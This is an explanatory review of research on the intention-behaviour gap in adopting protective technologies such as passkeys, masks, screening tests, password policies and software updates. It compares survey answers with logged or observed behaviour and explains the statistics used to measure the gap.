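# Do Stated Intentions Forecast Real Adoption of Protective Technologies?

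## Stated intentions, self-reported use and measured adoption

Protective technologies are tools that make some harm less likely or less severe, such as a second login step that stops a thief with a stolen password or an app that warns its user of contact with an infected person. Before they launch or fund such a tool, governments and companies want to know how many people will use it, and the cheapest way to find out is to ask. If 70% of the people who answer a survey say they would use it, usually fewer than 70% will. Psychologists use the term intention-behaviour gap for the share of people who intend to act but do not.

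An intention is a stated decision or plan to do something, which a person may give in a survey and a company in a public pledge. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) describes intentions as instructions people give themselves, with both a level (how much the person means to do) and a degree of commitment. A yes on a questionnaire records neither of these well. Self-reported use is what people say they already do. Measured adoption is use recorded in logs, accounts, downloads or audits, and it needs a denominator, the total from which the users were counted.

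Passkeys illustrate why it matters whether a figure is self-reported or measured. A passkey is a login credential stored on a phone or computer that replaces the password, and its owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. In self-reports from April 2026, 75% of 11,000 adults in ten countries said they had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts, according to *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes passkeys. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025) measures adoption using nine companies' own figures, in which 36% of all accounts had a passkey and 26% of sign-ins used one. These companies, which include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had offered passkeys for one to three years, so they are probably ahead of most of the internet. A year later, according to Dashlane (2026), which sells a password manager, passkeys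 still made up fewer than three in ten logins even at Google, the leader in its ranking.

All of these figures can be true together. If 75 of 100 people with ten accounts each have passkeys on just under five of their accounts, then 75% of people and 36% of accounts have a passkey. A planner who expected passkeys in three quarters of logins because three quarters of people had adopted them would overestimate their use by a factor of nearly three.

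Self-reports are sometimes wrong. In *Self-reported vs Directly Observed Face Mask Use in Kenya*, people reported always wearing a mask on 75.9% of their public outings, while observers saw 4.7% of 9,533 people in public places wearing one correctly. The researchers surveyed and observed different people, and the surveyed group had more women, but this imbalance does not explain the difference, because the figures for men alone were 74.7% and 4.6%. In a mask trial in Guinea-Bissau, *Effect of distributing locally produced cloth facemasks on COVID-19-like illness*, 92% reported wearing a mask whenever they left home, while observers saw 40% wearing one.

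Self-reported use is a bad check on an intention survey, because people who overstate their intentions may well overstate their use later. The two surveys then agree, and the forecaster concludes that the forecast was correct even though the use recorded in logs is lower.

### Stages, denominators and who flips the switch

Adoption happens in stages. Somebody first has to offer the protection, and then a person has to install it, switch it on, use it and keep using it. People drop out at every step. In the passkey figures, 93% of accounts were eligible for a passkey, but most account holders had not enrolled. Some people also use a protection improperly. Only half of the mask wearers in Guinea-Bissau covered both nose and mouth, so although 40% wore a mask, only about 20% wore one properly.

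The last stage, continued use, is the easiest to overlook because download counts do not fall when people stop using a protection. *Examining the Adoption and Abandonment of Security, Privacy, and Identity Theft Protection*, a survey of 902 people about 30 recommended practices, found that people abandoned practices when they saw little value in them, considered them inconvenient, or decided to rely on their own judgement instead.

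Readers therefore need to know what a percentage is a percentage of, and even specialists get this wrong. Biometric Update's *New benchmarking tool shows passkeys boost conversion success* reported the same 36% as a share of eligible accounts, where the FIDO Alliance had given it as a share of all accounts. The error makes little difference here because almost every account was eligible, but if only 20% had been, 36% of eligible accounts would have been about 7% of all accounts. Results also depend on when adoption is measured. In *Asking for a Friend*, Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found that people said they would install a software update within a week, but most users in the logs took a few weeks. Measuring adoption at day seven or at day sixty would therefore lead to quite different conclusions about the same intentions.

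How a protection reaches people also matters. Users must switch on an opt-in protection, a default is on unless they switch it off, and a mandate is one they cannot decline. Intentions are most relevant to opt-in protections. Under a default, many people logged as adopters have never heard of the protection and never formed an intention about it. Under a mandate, adoption depends on how many people stay with the service. People who dislike the protection enough may leave, which removes them from both the count of adopters and the total number of users.

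### Inclined abstainers, and errors that cancel

Orbell and Sheeran (1998), in *‘Inclined abstainers’*, asked 166 women who had never had a cervical screening test whether they were willing to have one, and checked their medical records a year later. Sorting people by intention and action gives four groups: inclined actors intend to act and do, inclined abstainers intend to act but do not, disinclined actors act without having intended to, and disinclined abstainers neither intend nor act. Of the willing women, 57% did not have the test within the year. Orbell and Sheeran had also asked questions based on a leading theory of precautions, but the answers did not reliably distinguish the willing women who had the test from those who did not. Asking people more about their motives may therefore not help a forecaster identify who will not follow through.

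An invented example shows how the groups add up to a forecast. Take 1,000 people, of whom 700 say they will use a protection.

| | Acted | Did not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to act | 350 (inclined actors) | 350 (inclined abstainers) | 700 |
| Did not intend to act | 30 (disinclined actors) | 270 (disinclined abstainers) | 300 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

Here 70% intended to adopt and 38% did. The intention-behaviour gap is 50%, because half of the 700 intenders did not adopt. The conversion rate is the share of people giving a certain answer who later adopt, and it is 50% for those who said yes and 10% for those who said no. Sheeran and Webb estimate that people carry out about half of their intentions. A planner who used that estimate to halve the 70% would forecast 35% adoption and miss the 30 disinclined actors, who said no but adopted.

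The 350 inclined abstainers may have answered honestly and not changed their minds. Someone who thinks they have a 60% chance of acting can truthfully say yes and still not act. The economist Charles Manski's best-case bounds on forecasts from stated intentions start from this observation.

With the same survey answers, if 560 of the 700 intenders and 140 of the 300 non-intenders adopt, total adoption is 700 out of 1,000. This matches the survey's 70% exactly, yet 280 people do the opposite of what they said. If 490 intenders and 210 non-intenders adopt instead, which is 70% of each group, the forecast of total adoption is still exact, but a person's answer no longer helps predict what that person will do.

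*Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013) matched pre-election interviews to official turnout records. In 2008, 84.1% of 11,025 Americans said they were "almost certain" to vote, and 84.1% voted. The percentages matched because the errors cancelled out. About 1,230 of those who said they were almost certain did not vote, and about as many people voted after giving a weaker answer, including more than half of those who had said they would not vote.

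The errors cancelled out by luck. In New Jersey a year later, 66% of about 13,300 respondents said they planned to vote and 41.5% did. These respondents were occasional voters, Black and Hispanic citizens who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006. A pollster could not have told from the answers alone whether the errors would cancel out. Even when the total is right, the errors can be concentrated in some groups. Younger, Black and nonpartisan respondents were more likely to say they would vote and then not do so. Such uneven errors are acceptable for a company deciding how much server capacity a new protection needs, but not for a health agency trying to find the people who will remain unprotected.

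### What r and d measure

Researchers rarely publish the whole table. They mostly report one of two statistics, and neither is a conversion rate.

The correlation, r, measures how closely two things move together across people, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly) for positive links. Its square is the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other, so an r of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of it. For a two-by-two table, r is the product of the two cells where answer and action agree (350 × 270) minus the product of the other two (350 × 30), divided by the square root of the product of the four totals (700 × 300 × 380 × 620), which gives 0.38. In the version where 560 of the people who said yes and 140 of those who said no acted, the group forecast was exactly right, but r is lower, at 0.33, because it depends on whether the people who say yes are the people who act, not on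 whether the totals match.

Rebar, Rhodes and Gardner (2019), in *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention*, made the same point with simulated data on exercise. They built two datasets with the same correlation between intention and activity (r = 0.49). In the first, where scores were normally distributed, 16% of people had high intentions and low activity, and 22% had low intentions and high activity. The second matched the skewed distributions of real exercise studies, where most people intend to exercise, and the shares became 30% and 4%. Intentions therefore underestimated the share of active people by 6 percentage points in the first dataset and overestimated it by 26 points in the second, a difference that cannot be seen from r alone.

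The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If d is 0.5, a person drawn at random from the group with the higher average will outscore a person drawn at random from the other group about 64% of the time. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns that these values are arbitrary and that a d of 0.1 can matter a great deal if the outcome is suicide.

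The correlation between intention and use (r) helps planners predict who will adopt a protection, but to estimate how much a campaign will raise use, they need an effect size (d) from an experiment. In such experiments, researchers raise one group's intentions and then compare its behaviour with another group's. The effect on behaviour tends to be smaller than the effect on intentions.

### Why protective technologies are a hard test

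Most research on intentions concerns behaviors such as exercise and diet, where people often feel or see some result. The benefit of a protective technology is that a harm does not happen, so someone who turns on a second login step and is never hacked cannot tell whether the step worked or nobody tried to break in. Sheeran and Webb note that people more often attain goals they frame as gaining something than goals they frame as preventing something, and that people act on intentions more often when the action is easy.

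Users, meanwhile, have to spend time on set-up right away, and then perhaps at every login. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017), a six-week study of 122 people, notes that security is almost never the reason ordinary users sit down at a computer. In the survey of 30 practices, people were less likely to adopt those that required repeated action than those that ran automatically or needed only occasional manual action.

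Questionnaires also remove some of the obstacles that they should measure. *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)* (Das, Faklaris and colleagues, 2022) groups the barriers to security behaviour under awareness, motivation and ability. A survey that describes a tool and then asks whether people would use it makes every respondent aware of the tool without requiring them to find the right menu. Their answers therefore mostly reflect motivation, in a setting where yes is the socially desirable answer.

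Adoption also often depends on someone else's decision. A website has to offer passkeys before a customer can use one, a friend has to install the same encrypted messenger, and an employer picks the login system for its staff. In the workforce half of its 2026 survey, the FIDO Alliance reports that 68% of organisations were "deploying, piloting, or rolling out" passkeys for employees. A trial in one department counts the same as a company-wide rollout in that figure, and an employer can do either without asking employees what they intend.

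## What meta-analyses say about how often intentions become actions

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one average, usually giving larger studies more weight. Psychologists have produced many on intentions and behaviour. Their results include three different measures: a "large" correlation between intentions and behaviour, a small effect on behaviour from raising intentions, and a failure rate of nearly half among people who intended to act.

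*Beyond the cross‐section* explains that researchers use "intention-behaviour gap" in two ways. Some measure the share of variation in behaviour that intentions explain, while others group people by whether they intended to act and whether they did. With a correlation of 0.42, intentions leave about 82% of the variation unexplained, yet half of the people who intend to act may still do so. A reported gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure the study used.

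### Do intentions predict behaviour?

A widely cited figure comes from a 2002 review in which the psychologist Paschal Sheeran pooled ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies. Sheeran and Webb report an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour. The studies had 82,107 participants in total, and intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in participants' behaviour, according to *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015).

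Newer meta-analyses find lower average correlations. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combined six meta-analyses of prospective studies, which measure intentions first and behaviour afterwards. Across 465 studies, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.42, so intentions accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found almost the same correlation for exercise alone, 0.41 across 47,548 people.

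The correlation falls much further once researchers take past behaviour into account. Conner and Norman could do this for 239 studies, using a partial correlation, which is roughly the correlation among people who behaved alike before the survey. It was 0.22, so intentions accounted for only about 5% of the variation that past behaviour had left unexplained. For example, someone who already runs three times a week will say they intend to run next week, and probably will. Cases like this raise the ordinary correlation, although a record of last month's runs would have predicted the same behaviour.

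A company that already has logs of who uses a protection should therefore expect a survey to add only a little to its forecast of who will keep using it. For example, in *Why Do Even Strong Intenders Sometimes Fail to Act?*, Conner and Norman (2024) asked 392 student members of a university sports centre whether they intended to exercise there at least three times a week, then counted their visits using swipe-card records. The 127 students who gave the strongest possible answer averaged 2.91 visits a week over the next two weeks, close to the intended minimum of three, but the standard deviation was 2.64 visits, so students with identical answers behaved very differently. Their visits in the three weeks before the survey correlated with their later visits at 0.57.

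The partial correlation may be somewhat too low. Researchers usually measure past and later behaviour the same way, often with the same questionnaire, which inflates the correlation between them and leaves less for intentions to explain. Conner and Norman raise this problem for attitudes, and it applies equally to intentions.

The higher figure of 0.42 is probably too generous for a new technology, even though there is no past use to take into account. Part of the 0.42 comes from people continuing what they already did, which they cannot do with a product that has just launched. Sheeran and Webb describe an inverted U, in which experience with a behaviour at first makes intentions better predictors, because it steadies them, and later makes them worse predictors, because habit takes over. First-time adopters are at the start of that curve, before experience has steadied their intentions.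 The best available substitute for data on past use may be a record of what the same people did when offered similar protections.

The outcomes in these studies are also often self-reported. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, cite a meta-analysis of many behaviours in which intentions, together with people's sense of control over the behaviour, explained 31% of the variation in self-reports but 20% in objective measures. For physical activity the figures were 26% and 12%. Most of the studies concern health, which Conner and Norman (2025) count as a weakness of the field. Driving, one of the few other subjects in their table, has the highest correlation (0.58), so an average drawn from health could be too high or too low for security software.

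### Does raising intentions change behaviour?

A correlation between intentions and behaviour cannot show what a campaign will achieve, because people with strong intentions may also have more time, money or practice. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to a treatment or control group. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 such experiments. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36.

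In *Experimental evidence for the intention-behavior relationship in the physical activity domain*, Rhodes and Dickau (2012) found a weaker link across 11 experiments on exercise, where a rise of 0.45 in intentions went with a change of 0.15 in behaviour. They called such changes in behaviour "trivial". In *Effective techniques for changing physical activity and healthy eating intentions and behaviour*, McDermott, Oliver and colleagues (2016) found changes of 0.64 in intentions and 0.41 in behaviour across 23 studies.

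The table converts effect sizes into percentages, which are easier to picture. The conversion assumes that 30% of the control group say they would adopt the protection and 30% adopt it. It also assumes that people's willingness follows a bell curve and that everyone above a certain point says yes or adopts.

| Experiments | Effect on intentions (d) | Effect on behaviour (d) | Say yes after the campaign | Adopt after the campaign |
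|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 on various behaviours | 0.66 | 0.36 | 55% | 43% |
| 11 on physical activity | 0.45 | 0.15 | 47% | 35% |
| 23 on activity and diet | 0.64 | 0.41 | 55% | 45% |

In the first row, the share saying yes rises by 25 percentage points and the share adopting rises by 13. A planner who surveyed people before and after such a campaign and assumed that adoption had changed as much as their answers would overestimate the increase by a factor of about two, and by a factor of more than three for physical activity.

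Researchers sometimes treat intentions as actions. Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, objected to an online study of nearly 8,000 people whose title said that behavioural interventions "motivate action" on climate change. The study had measured intentions to share information and to live more sustainably, but not whether anyone did so.

How much of the change in behaviour is due to intentions is less clear than the pooled figures suggest. Conner and Norman (2025) report that Webb and Sheeran (2006) also found 15 experiments whose treatments had failed to raise intentions (d = 0.07), yet behaviour in those experiments still changed by 0.20. More than half of the 0.36 change in behaviour might therefore have happened without any rise in intentions, perhaps because the treatments also built skills or confidence, though this is a rough comparison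 between different sets of experiments. However, the experiments that raised intentions most also tended to change behaviour most, with a correlation of 0.57 between the two effects.

McDermott and colleagues' results are discouraging for awareness campaigns. Treatments that included information about a behaviour's general consequences raised intentions more than treatments without it (0.85 against 0.54), but had almost the same effect on behaviour (0.40 against 0.42). No single technique reliably increased the behaviour, although with so few studies the researchers could easily have missed one that worked. The kind of behaviour mattered more, with effects on behaviour about twice as large for diet as for physical activity (0.59 against 0.29), even though the gains in intention did not differ reliably.

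All three meta-analyses also included only experiments in which the treatment had significantly raised intentions, which makes their figures optimistic for planning. That rule is sensible for testing whether intentions cause behaviour, but a planner cannot know in advance that a campaign will raise intentions. McDermott and colleagues kept 25 reports and excluded 28 because the treatment had not raised intentions. In a separate meta-analysis of 70 interventions designed to raise intentions, the average gain was 0.34, about half of what Webb and Sheeran found in experiments that had succeeded in raising them, so behaviour presumably changes less as well.

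In the 47 experiments, effects on behaviour were also larger when researchers measured behaviour within about eleven weeks than when they waited longer. A pilot that measures adoption one month after a campaign may therefore overstate how much adoption remains after a year.

### How many intenders act?

Studies that count how many people acted as they intended are the most useful for forecasting total uptake. Sheeran's 2002 review did this for exercise, condom use and cancer screening. Prestwich and colleagues report that in the median study, 47% of the people who intended to act did not, and 7% of those who did not intend to act acted.

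*How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (Rhodes and de Bruijn, 2013) pooled ten studies that sorted people by whether they intended to meet public health guidelines for physical activity and whether they then met them. A larger meta-analysis did the same in 2023.

| | 2013 (3,899 people) | 2023 (29,600 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to and did | 42% | 38.7% |
| Intended to and did not | 36% | 33.0% |
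| Did not intend to but did | 2% | 4.2% |
| Did not intend to and did not | 21% | 26.0% |
| Share of intenders who did not act | 46% | 47.6% |

The 2023 shares add up to 101.9% because the researchers pooled each of the four groups separately across the 25 samples, so the averages need not total 100%. For the same reason, dividing the 33.0% by the total share of intenders gives 46.0% instead of 47.6%. The differences are small, but a forecast based on the table should use shares rescaled to total 100%. After rescaling, about 70% of people intended to be active and about 42% were.

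Specialists have misread the denominators in this table. Conner and Norman (2022) wrote that 42% of intenders acted in the 2013 meta-analysis, and they repeated the figure in 2024. But the 42% is a share of all participants, and the share of intenders who acted was 42 out of 78, or 54%. The same mistake turned the 2% of participants who acted without intending to into 2% of non-intenders. The correct share of non-intenders who acted is about 9%, and in the 2023 data it is about 14%.

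Those non-intenders can matter a great deal when few people want a protection. Suppose that 10 people in 100 say they will adopt it and 90 say they will not. If half of the first group and 14% of the second adopt, there will be about 18 adopters, 13 of whom said no. Halving the 10% would give a forecast of 5%, less than a third of actual adoption. Exercise rates may not carry over to software, but the same problem arises for any protection that few people intend to adopt and a non-trivial share of the others adopt anyway.

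The "about half" figure varies, partly with who counts as an intender. In one study of physical activity that used a seven-point scale, 51% of the people who chose the top answer reported acting, compared with 28% of those who chose the mildest yes. Forecasters therefore prefer to use a separate conversion rate for each answer. The figure also varies with the intended action and the conditions.

### When intentions are more likely to become actions

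Among the factors that strengthen or weaken the link between intention and behaviour, which researchers call moderators, the stability of the intention has the most consistent support. An intention can guide an action only if the person still holds it when the time comes. Researchers measure stability by asking the same people the same question twice, weeks or months apart, and seeing how much their answers change. In seven studies of physical activity, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people with stable intentions and at 0.27 among people with unstable ones. A later review of moderators in exercise research found a significant effect of stability in 10 of 13 tests.

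Stability may also explain why people act more reliably on intentions when they expect to regret not acting, feel certain, or have done the thing before. Sheeran and Webb cite evidence that these factors matter because they keep intentions steady. Researchers cannot distinguish steady intentions from passing ones with a single survey, but they can by interviewing some respondents again a month later. Someone who first hears of a protection in the questionnaire has had no time to form a steady view of it, so their yes probably reflects an unstable intention.

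Difficulty has a more modest effect on whether people act on their intentions. Hagger, Cheung and colleagues, in *Moderation Effects in the Theory of Planned Behavior*, tested whether people do so more when they feel in control of the behaviour. Across 36 tests, a one-unit rise in intention went with a 0.42-unit rise in behaviour among people who felt little control and a 0.56-unit rise among people who felt a lot. In earlier reviews, roughly half of the individual studies found the effect. One explanation is that these studies ask people how hard a task seems, and people judge difficulty poorly until they try the task.

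Difficulty may also explain why intentions often predict behaviour less well among poorer people, for whom the same goal can take a larger share of their time and money. People in rich and poor districts could therefore express equal enthusiasm in a survey but adopt a technology at different rates. The evidence is uneven, however. In research on physical activity, only one of five tests found that income affected how well intentions predicted behaviour.

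Conflict with other goals weakened the link between intention and action in six of nine tests. People mostly give mundane reasons for not acting. Among women who had intended to examine their breasts for lumps but had not done so, 70% said they forgot, and 45% of people who failed to exercise as intended said they were too busy, according to Prestwich and colleagues. In one laboratory experiment, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when the researchers divided their attention.

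Part of the gap between intention and action can therefore close without anyone changing their mind. Prestwich and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants could collect a coupon from a nearby room. Of the half who planned when, where and how they would collect it, 80% did so, compared with 50% of the half who planned how they would spend it. Collecting the coupon was a small errand on the same day, so the benefit may be smaller for a harder task weeks later. Still, a forecast should account for whether a launch includes a prompt at the moment when people can act.

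People seem to carry out intentions more often when the action is one-off than when it must be repeated. In the 2024 paper on strong intenders, 651 people gave the strongest possible answer when asked whether they would use a bowel screening kit, and 96.8% returned it, according to records. For eight COVID-19 precautions, such as wearing a mask or opening a window, British adults with equally strong intentions reported full compliance two months later in 51.8% of cases.

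The comparison exaggerates the effect of repetition. The screening study included only people who had returned a completed questionnaire about screening, and 95.5% of them returned the kit, whatever their answer. Orbell and Sheeran studied women who had never had a cervical screening test, and most of those who were willing to have one still did not. Both studies concerned a single screening test but had very different results, so the choice of participants mattered at least as much as how often people had to act.

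Repetition also introduces the problem of habit. *Habit and intention in everyday life*, a meta-analysis by Ouellette and Wood (1998), found that well-practised behaviour in a constant setting becomes automatic, so how often people did it before predicts whether they will do it again. Conscious intentions matter more when the behaviour is new or the setting is unstable or difficult. An intention can guide someone to install a password manager, because that is a new action. Using it at every login means overcoming a habit of typing passwords that may be decades old, and an intention stated once in a survey predicts that only weakly.

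### Defaults and the dispute over nudges

All of this evidence concerns actions that people have to take themselves, so neither the correlation between intentions and actions nor the share of intenders who act helps to forecast uptake when people get a technology by default.

Defaults are a type of nudge, a technique that changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. Researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general. Publication bias inflates pooled averages because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Conner and Norman (2025) cite a 2022 analysis by Maier and colleagues, which suggests that nudges have no effect on behaviour, to argue that the modest effects of intentions are respectable by comparison.

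The average effect of all nudges is a poor guide to the effect of defaults because it also covers reminders, labels and other techniques that still rely on people to act. A planner who intends to switch a protection on for everyone would do better to find out how many users switched off a comparable default, which companies can see in their logs.

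## Security studies that checked answers against recorded behaviour

Most of the evidence so far concerns health, where researchers can check an answer against a medical record or a returned test kit. Security researchers have also run many surveys of intentions, but few of them recorded what the same people later did.

### Protection motivation theory

Much of this research uses protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers published in 1975 to explain how warnings change risky health behaviour. According to the theory, a person who learns of a danger makes two judgements. In the threat appraisal, they consider how bad the harm would be, how likely it is to affect them and what they enjoy about the risky behaviour. In the coping appraisal, they consider whether the precaution works (response efficacy), whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy) and how much money,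 time or trouble it would take (response cost). Someone deciding whether to back up a laptop, for example, weighs the loss of their photos and the chance of a disk failure against the price of a drive and their doubts about setting it up. Together, the two appraisals produce a motivation to protect oneself, which researchers usually measure as an intention.

Most security studies measure only intentions. *Individual and Contextual Variables of Cyber Security Behaviour*, a master's thesis (de Bruin, 2022), sorted published studies by what they had measured. Of 39 entries, 27 measured intentions, eight measured precautions that people reported taking, and only four measured behaviour that researchers had observed, such as how people responded to a phishing email. The list is not a random sample, but the imbalance is large. Surveys are cheap, whereas recording behaviour requires access to people's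 devices or an employer's systems. Many researchers also assume that intentions are a good enough substitute for behaviour, because the two correlate fairly well in other fields.

The usual questions are also vague. A typical one asks employees whether they agree that "I intend to comply with the requirements of the information security policy". De Bruin points out that people can agree without knowing what the policy requires, and that one policy may cover passwords, remote access and much else. Even with complete logs, a researcher would struggle to tell which action the answer was supposed to predict.

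Two meta-analyses have pooled tests of protection motivation theory. *A Test of Protection Motivation Theory in the Information Security Literature* (Mou, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) combined 92 studies. People intended to protect themselves when they thought the harm would be severe, the precaution would work and they were able to take it. The evidence on perceived likelihood of harm was mixed, and the perceived burden of taking the precaution ("response cost") did not reliably predict intentions. *A Meta-Analysis of Studies on Protection Motivation Theory and Information Security Behaviour* (Sommestad, Karlzén and Hallberg, 2015) pooled 28 surveys and found that the theory fitted slightly better when the behaviour was voluntary (correlations were 0.03 higher on average) and when it was specific (0.05 higher). Threat appraisal mattered more when the threat was to the respondents themselves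 rather than to their employer or someone else (0.08 higher).

Mou and colleagues likewise found that the theory generally worked better in people's private lives than at work. Yet the link between intention and behaviour was strongest at work and where people had rules to follow. Employees may follow through more because their employers check. They may also be reluctant to admit breaking a rule they have just said they intend to follow, which would make the link look stronger than it is. Self-reports cannot distinguish these explanations, and the data Sommestad and colleagues pooled all came from surveys. If the 92 studies resemble the ones in de Bruin's list, only about one in ten observed any behaviour.

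The result for response cost is the most useful for a forecaster. The trouble of using a protection may affect what people do even if it barely affects what they say they intend, and only a study that records behaviour can test this.

### When the secure choice takes more effort

Jenkins, Durcikova and Nunamaker (2021), in *Mitigating the Security Intention-Behavior Gap*, ran three experiments in which they varied the effort a security rule required and recorded whether students followed it.

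In the first, 80 students played new employees at a company. They watched a five-minute training video, read the company's password policy and rated on a seven-point scale how firmly they intended to follow it. They then compiled a financial report, which required logging in to several internal systems. One group created a single password for all the systems, and the other created a different password for each of three systems. Software scored every password from 0 to 5, with up to one point each for length (15 characters earned the full point), a mix of upper- and lower-case letters, a special character, a number, and the absence of dictionary words.

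Students with one password scored 3.36 on average, and students with three scored 1.70. Intentions also mattered less in the second group, where each extra point of intention went with about 0.27 more points of compliance, compared with 0.74 in the first.

The researchers' regression predicts that a student who gave the middle answer of 4 would score about 2.0 with one password and 1.3 with three, a drop of 0.8. For a student who gave the top answer of 7, the predicted scores are about 4.3 and 2.1, a drop of 2.2. The extra effort therefore lowered predicted scores most among students who gave the highest answers.

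In the second experiment, 147 students ordered supplies from an online vendor. About half logged in with only a password. The others also had to set up a token, a device that shows a new code every 60 seconds, and enter a code from it at each login. Passwords scored 2.78 in the token group and 3.60 in the password-only group. The weight of intention fell from 0.40 to about 0.09, so how firmly students with a token had said they would follow the policy hardly mattered.

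Both experiments measured password strength, not whether people adopt a second login step. Everyone in the token group had to use the token, so Jenkins and colleagues could not learn how many would have accepted one. A weaker password may be a reasonable response to having a token, since a thief would need both the password and the token.

Students who came to the session later also scored lower, by 0.03 points for each day since they had watched the training video and stated their intentions. The longest delay was 26 days, which corresponds to about 0.8 points, as much as the difference between the two groups. But the students booked their own sessions, so the less conscientious ones may have come later.

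In the third experiment, 156 students working on their own computers had to recommend a printer for a client, under a policy that forbade them to reveal anything about the client to outsiders. They visited two vendor websites that the researchers had built, where a chatbot posing as a sales representative asked who the printer was for. Of the 79 students who saw a reminder of the policy just before each visit, 71 kept the client's details to themselves, compared with only about half of the 77 who saw no reminder. The students' average intention to follow the policy had been 6.2 out of 7.

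| Experiment | Less effort | More effort | Compliance with less and more effort | Weight of intention with less and more effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (80 students) | One password | Three passwords | 3.36 and 1.70 out of 5 | 0.74 and 0.27 |
| 2 (147 students) | Password only | Password and token | 3.60 and 2.78 out of 5 | 0.40 and 0.09 |
| 3 (156 students) | Reminder before each visit | Policy to memorise | 90% and about 50% | 0.71 and −0.08 |

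The weights in the third row are on a different scale because the outcome was a yes or no, but the pattern is the same. The third experiment is weaker evidence about effort than the other two. A reminder saves people the work of memorising a policy, but it also stops them from forgetting it, and forgetting is a common reason people don't act on their intentions.

These averages show that effort lowered compliance among the students who took part, but Jenkins and colleagues report that it had no significant direct effect in any of the experiments. In a regression of this kind, the direct effect is the effect on a person whose intention is zero, and no student could score zero because the scale started at 1.

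Jenkins and colleagues also asked students how much control they felt they had over following the policy, and the answers did not reliably predict compliance in any experiment. This supports the suspicion that people judge a task's difficulty poorly until they try it. The researchers suggest that people with weak intentions have already allowed for the effort involved, while people with strong intentions have not thought about it. They propose testing this by explaining the effort before asking about intentions. A survey on a new protection could likewise walk respondents through the set-up first.

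These effects may not be the same size in ordinary life. The participants were all students acting out a job in which they had nothing of their own to lose, and they could choose weak passwords that many real systems would reject. However, the researchers showed them the exact rules before asking about their intentions, which should have made their answers unusually good predictors.

### Do self-reports match the logs?

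*Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* compared survey answers with six weeks of recorded data and found a correlation for only a small number of behaviours, most of which require a specific, regular action. People ought to find it harder to predict what they will do than to report what they already do.

For *Understanding Password Choices*, Wash, Rader and colleagues (2016) used a browser add-on to log the passwords that 134 students typed into websites over about six weeks. The add-on recorded each password in scrambled form, with an estimate of its complexity. Students who said they more often "use good passwords" had more complex ones, but the correlation was 0.19, so their answers accounted for less than 4% of the variation. One step up the five-point scale was associated with a gain in complexity roughly equal to replacing one letter with a number in an all-letter password. Students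 who said they used different passwords for different accounts re-used passwords slightly less, but the correlation was −0.12 and could easily be chance.

Wash and colleagues call these answers intentions. The options ran from "never" to "always", though, so they are closer to self-reported use.

Some of the mismatch may come from what students were counting. Their answers correlated at only 0.12 with the complexity of their strongest password and at 0.07 with that of their weakest. The correlation was highest (0.23) when the researchers averaged over websites, counting a password once for each site where the student had entered it. Under that method, a student who uses one strong password on nine sites counts as having nine strong passwords, even though a thief who got that password could open all nine accounts.

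The two studies probably share most of their participants, because 122 of the 134 students answered the question about re-use and the 2017 study had 122 participants. They are best treated as roughly one piece of evidence, from students at one university.

Redmiles and colleagues had far more data on a single behaviour, with 517,932 logged software updates and 2,092 survey respondents who saw the same 11 update messages. They asked some respondents how soon they would install the update and others what they would advise a friend to do. The advice to friends was further from the logged behaviour, even though survey designers use such questions to reduce boasting. Respondents typically said they would update within a week themselves but would advise a friend to update immediately. The typical delay in the logs was a few weeks. The friend question seems to have measured what people think one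 should do.

A more representative sample did not make the answers more accurate either. Respondents from a panel matched to the US census typically said they would update immediately, while workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, typically said within a week, which was closer to the logged behaviour.

In both the survey and the logs, people who usually update quickly also did so for the update in question. But each step up in usual speed multiplied the odds of a faster update by about 5.9 in the survey and by only about 1.6 in the logs. The survey figure is probably higher because respondents wanted their answers to be consistent with one another. A forecaster who estimated the influence of past habits from the survey alone would greatly exaggerate it.

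Respondents were also insensitive to details that slowed real users down. In the logs, the odds of a faster update were about half as high for an Adobe Reader message that mentioned a restart as for one that did not. In the survey, mentioning a restart made no significant difference. The two messages came out two years apart, so the restart may not explain the whole difference in the logs, but the result fits the experiments on effort, since survey respondents did not have to interrupt their work to restart.

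The logs date from 2009 to 2013 and the survey from 2018, although Redmiles and colleagues found no consistent trend in updating speed over the logged years. A more important limit is that the logs covered only machines that eventually installed the update, so the researchers dropped respondents who said they would not update. The comparison therefore measures how much people understate their delays, but not how many never update.

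Better results come from Egelman, Harbach and Peer (2016), in *Behavior Ever Follows Intention?*, who tested the Security Behavior Intentions Scale, a standard questionnaire with four parts. Each part correlated with a matching behaviour:

- People who scored high on awareness were more likely to identify a phishing website, a fake site built to steal logins.
- High scores on passwords went with creating passwords that could not be cracked quickly.
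- High scores on updating went with applying software updates.
- High scores on securing devices went with using a lock screen on a smartphone.

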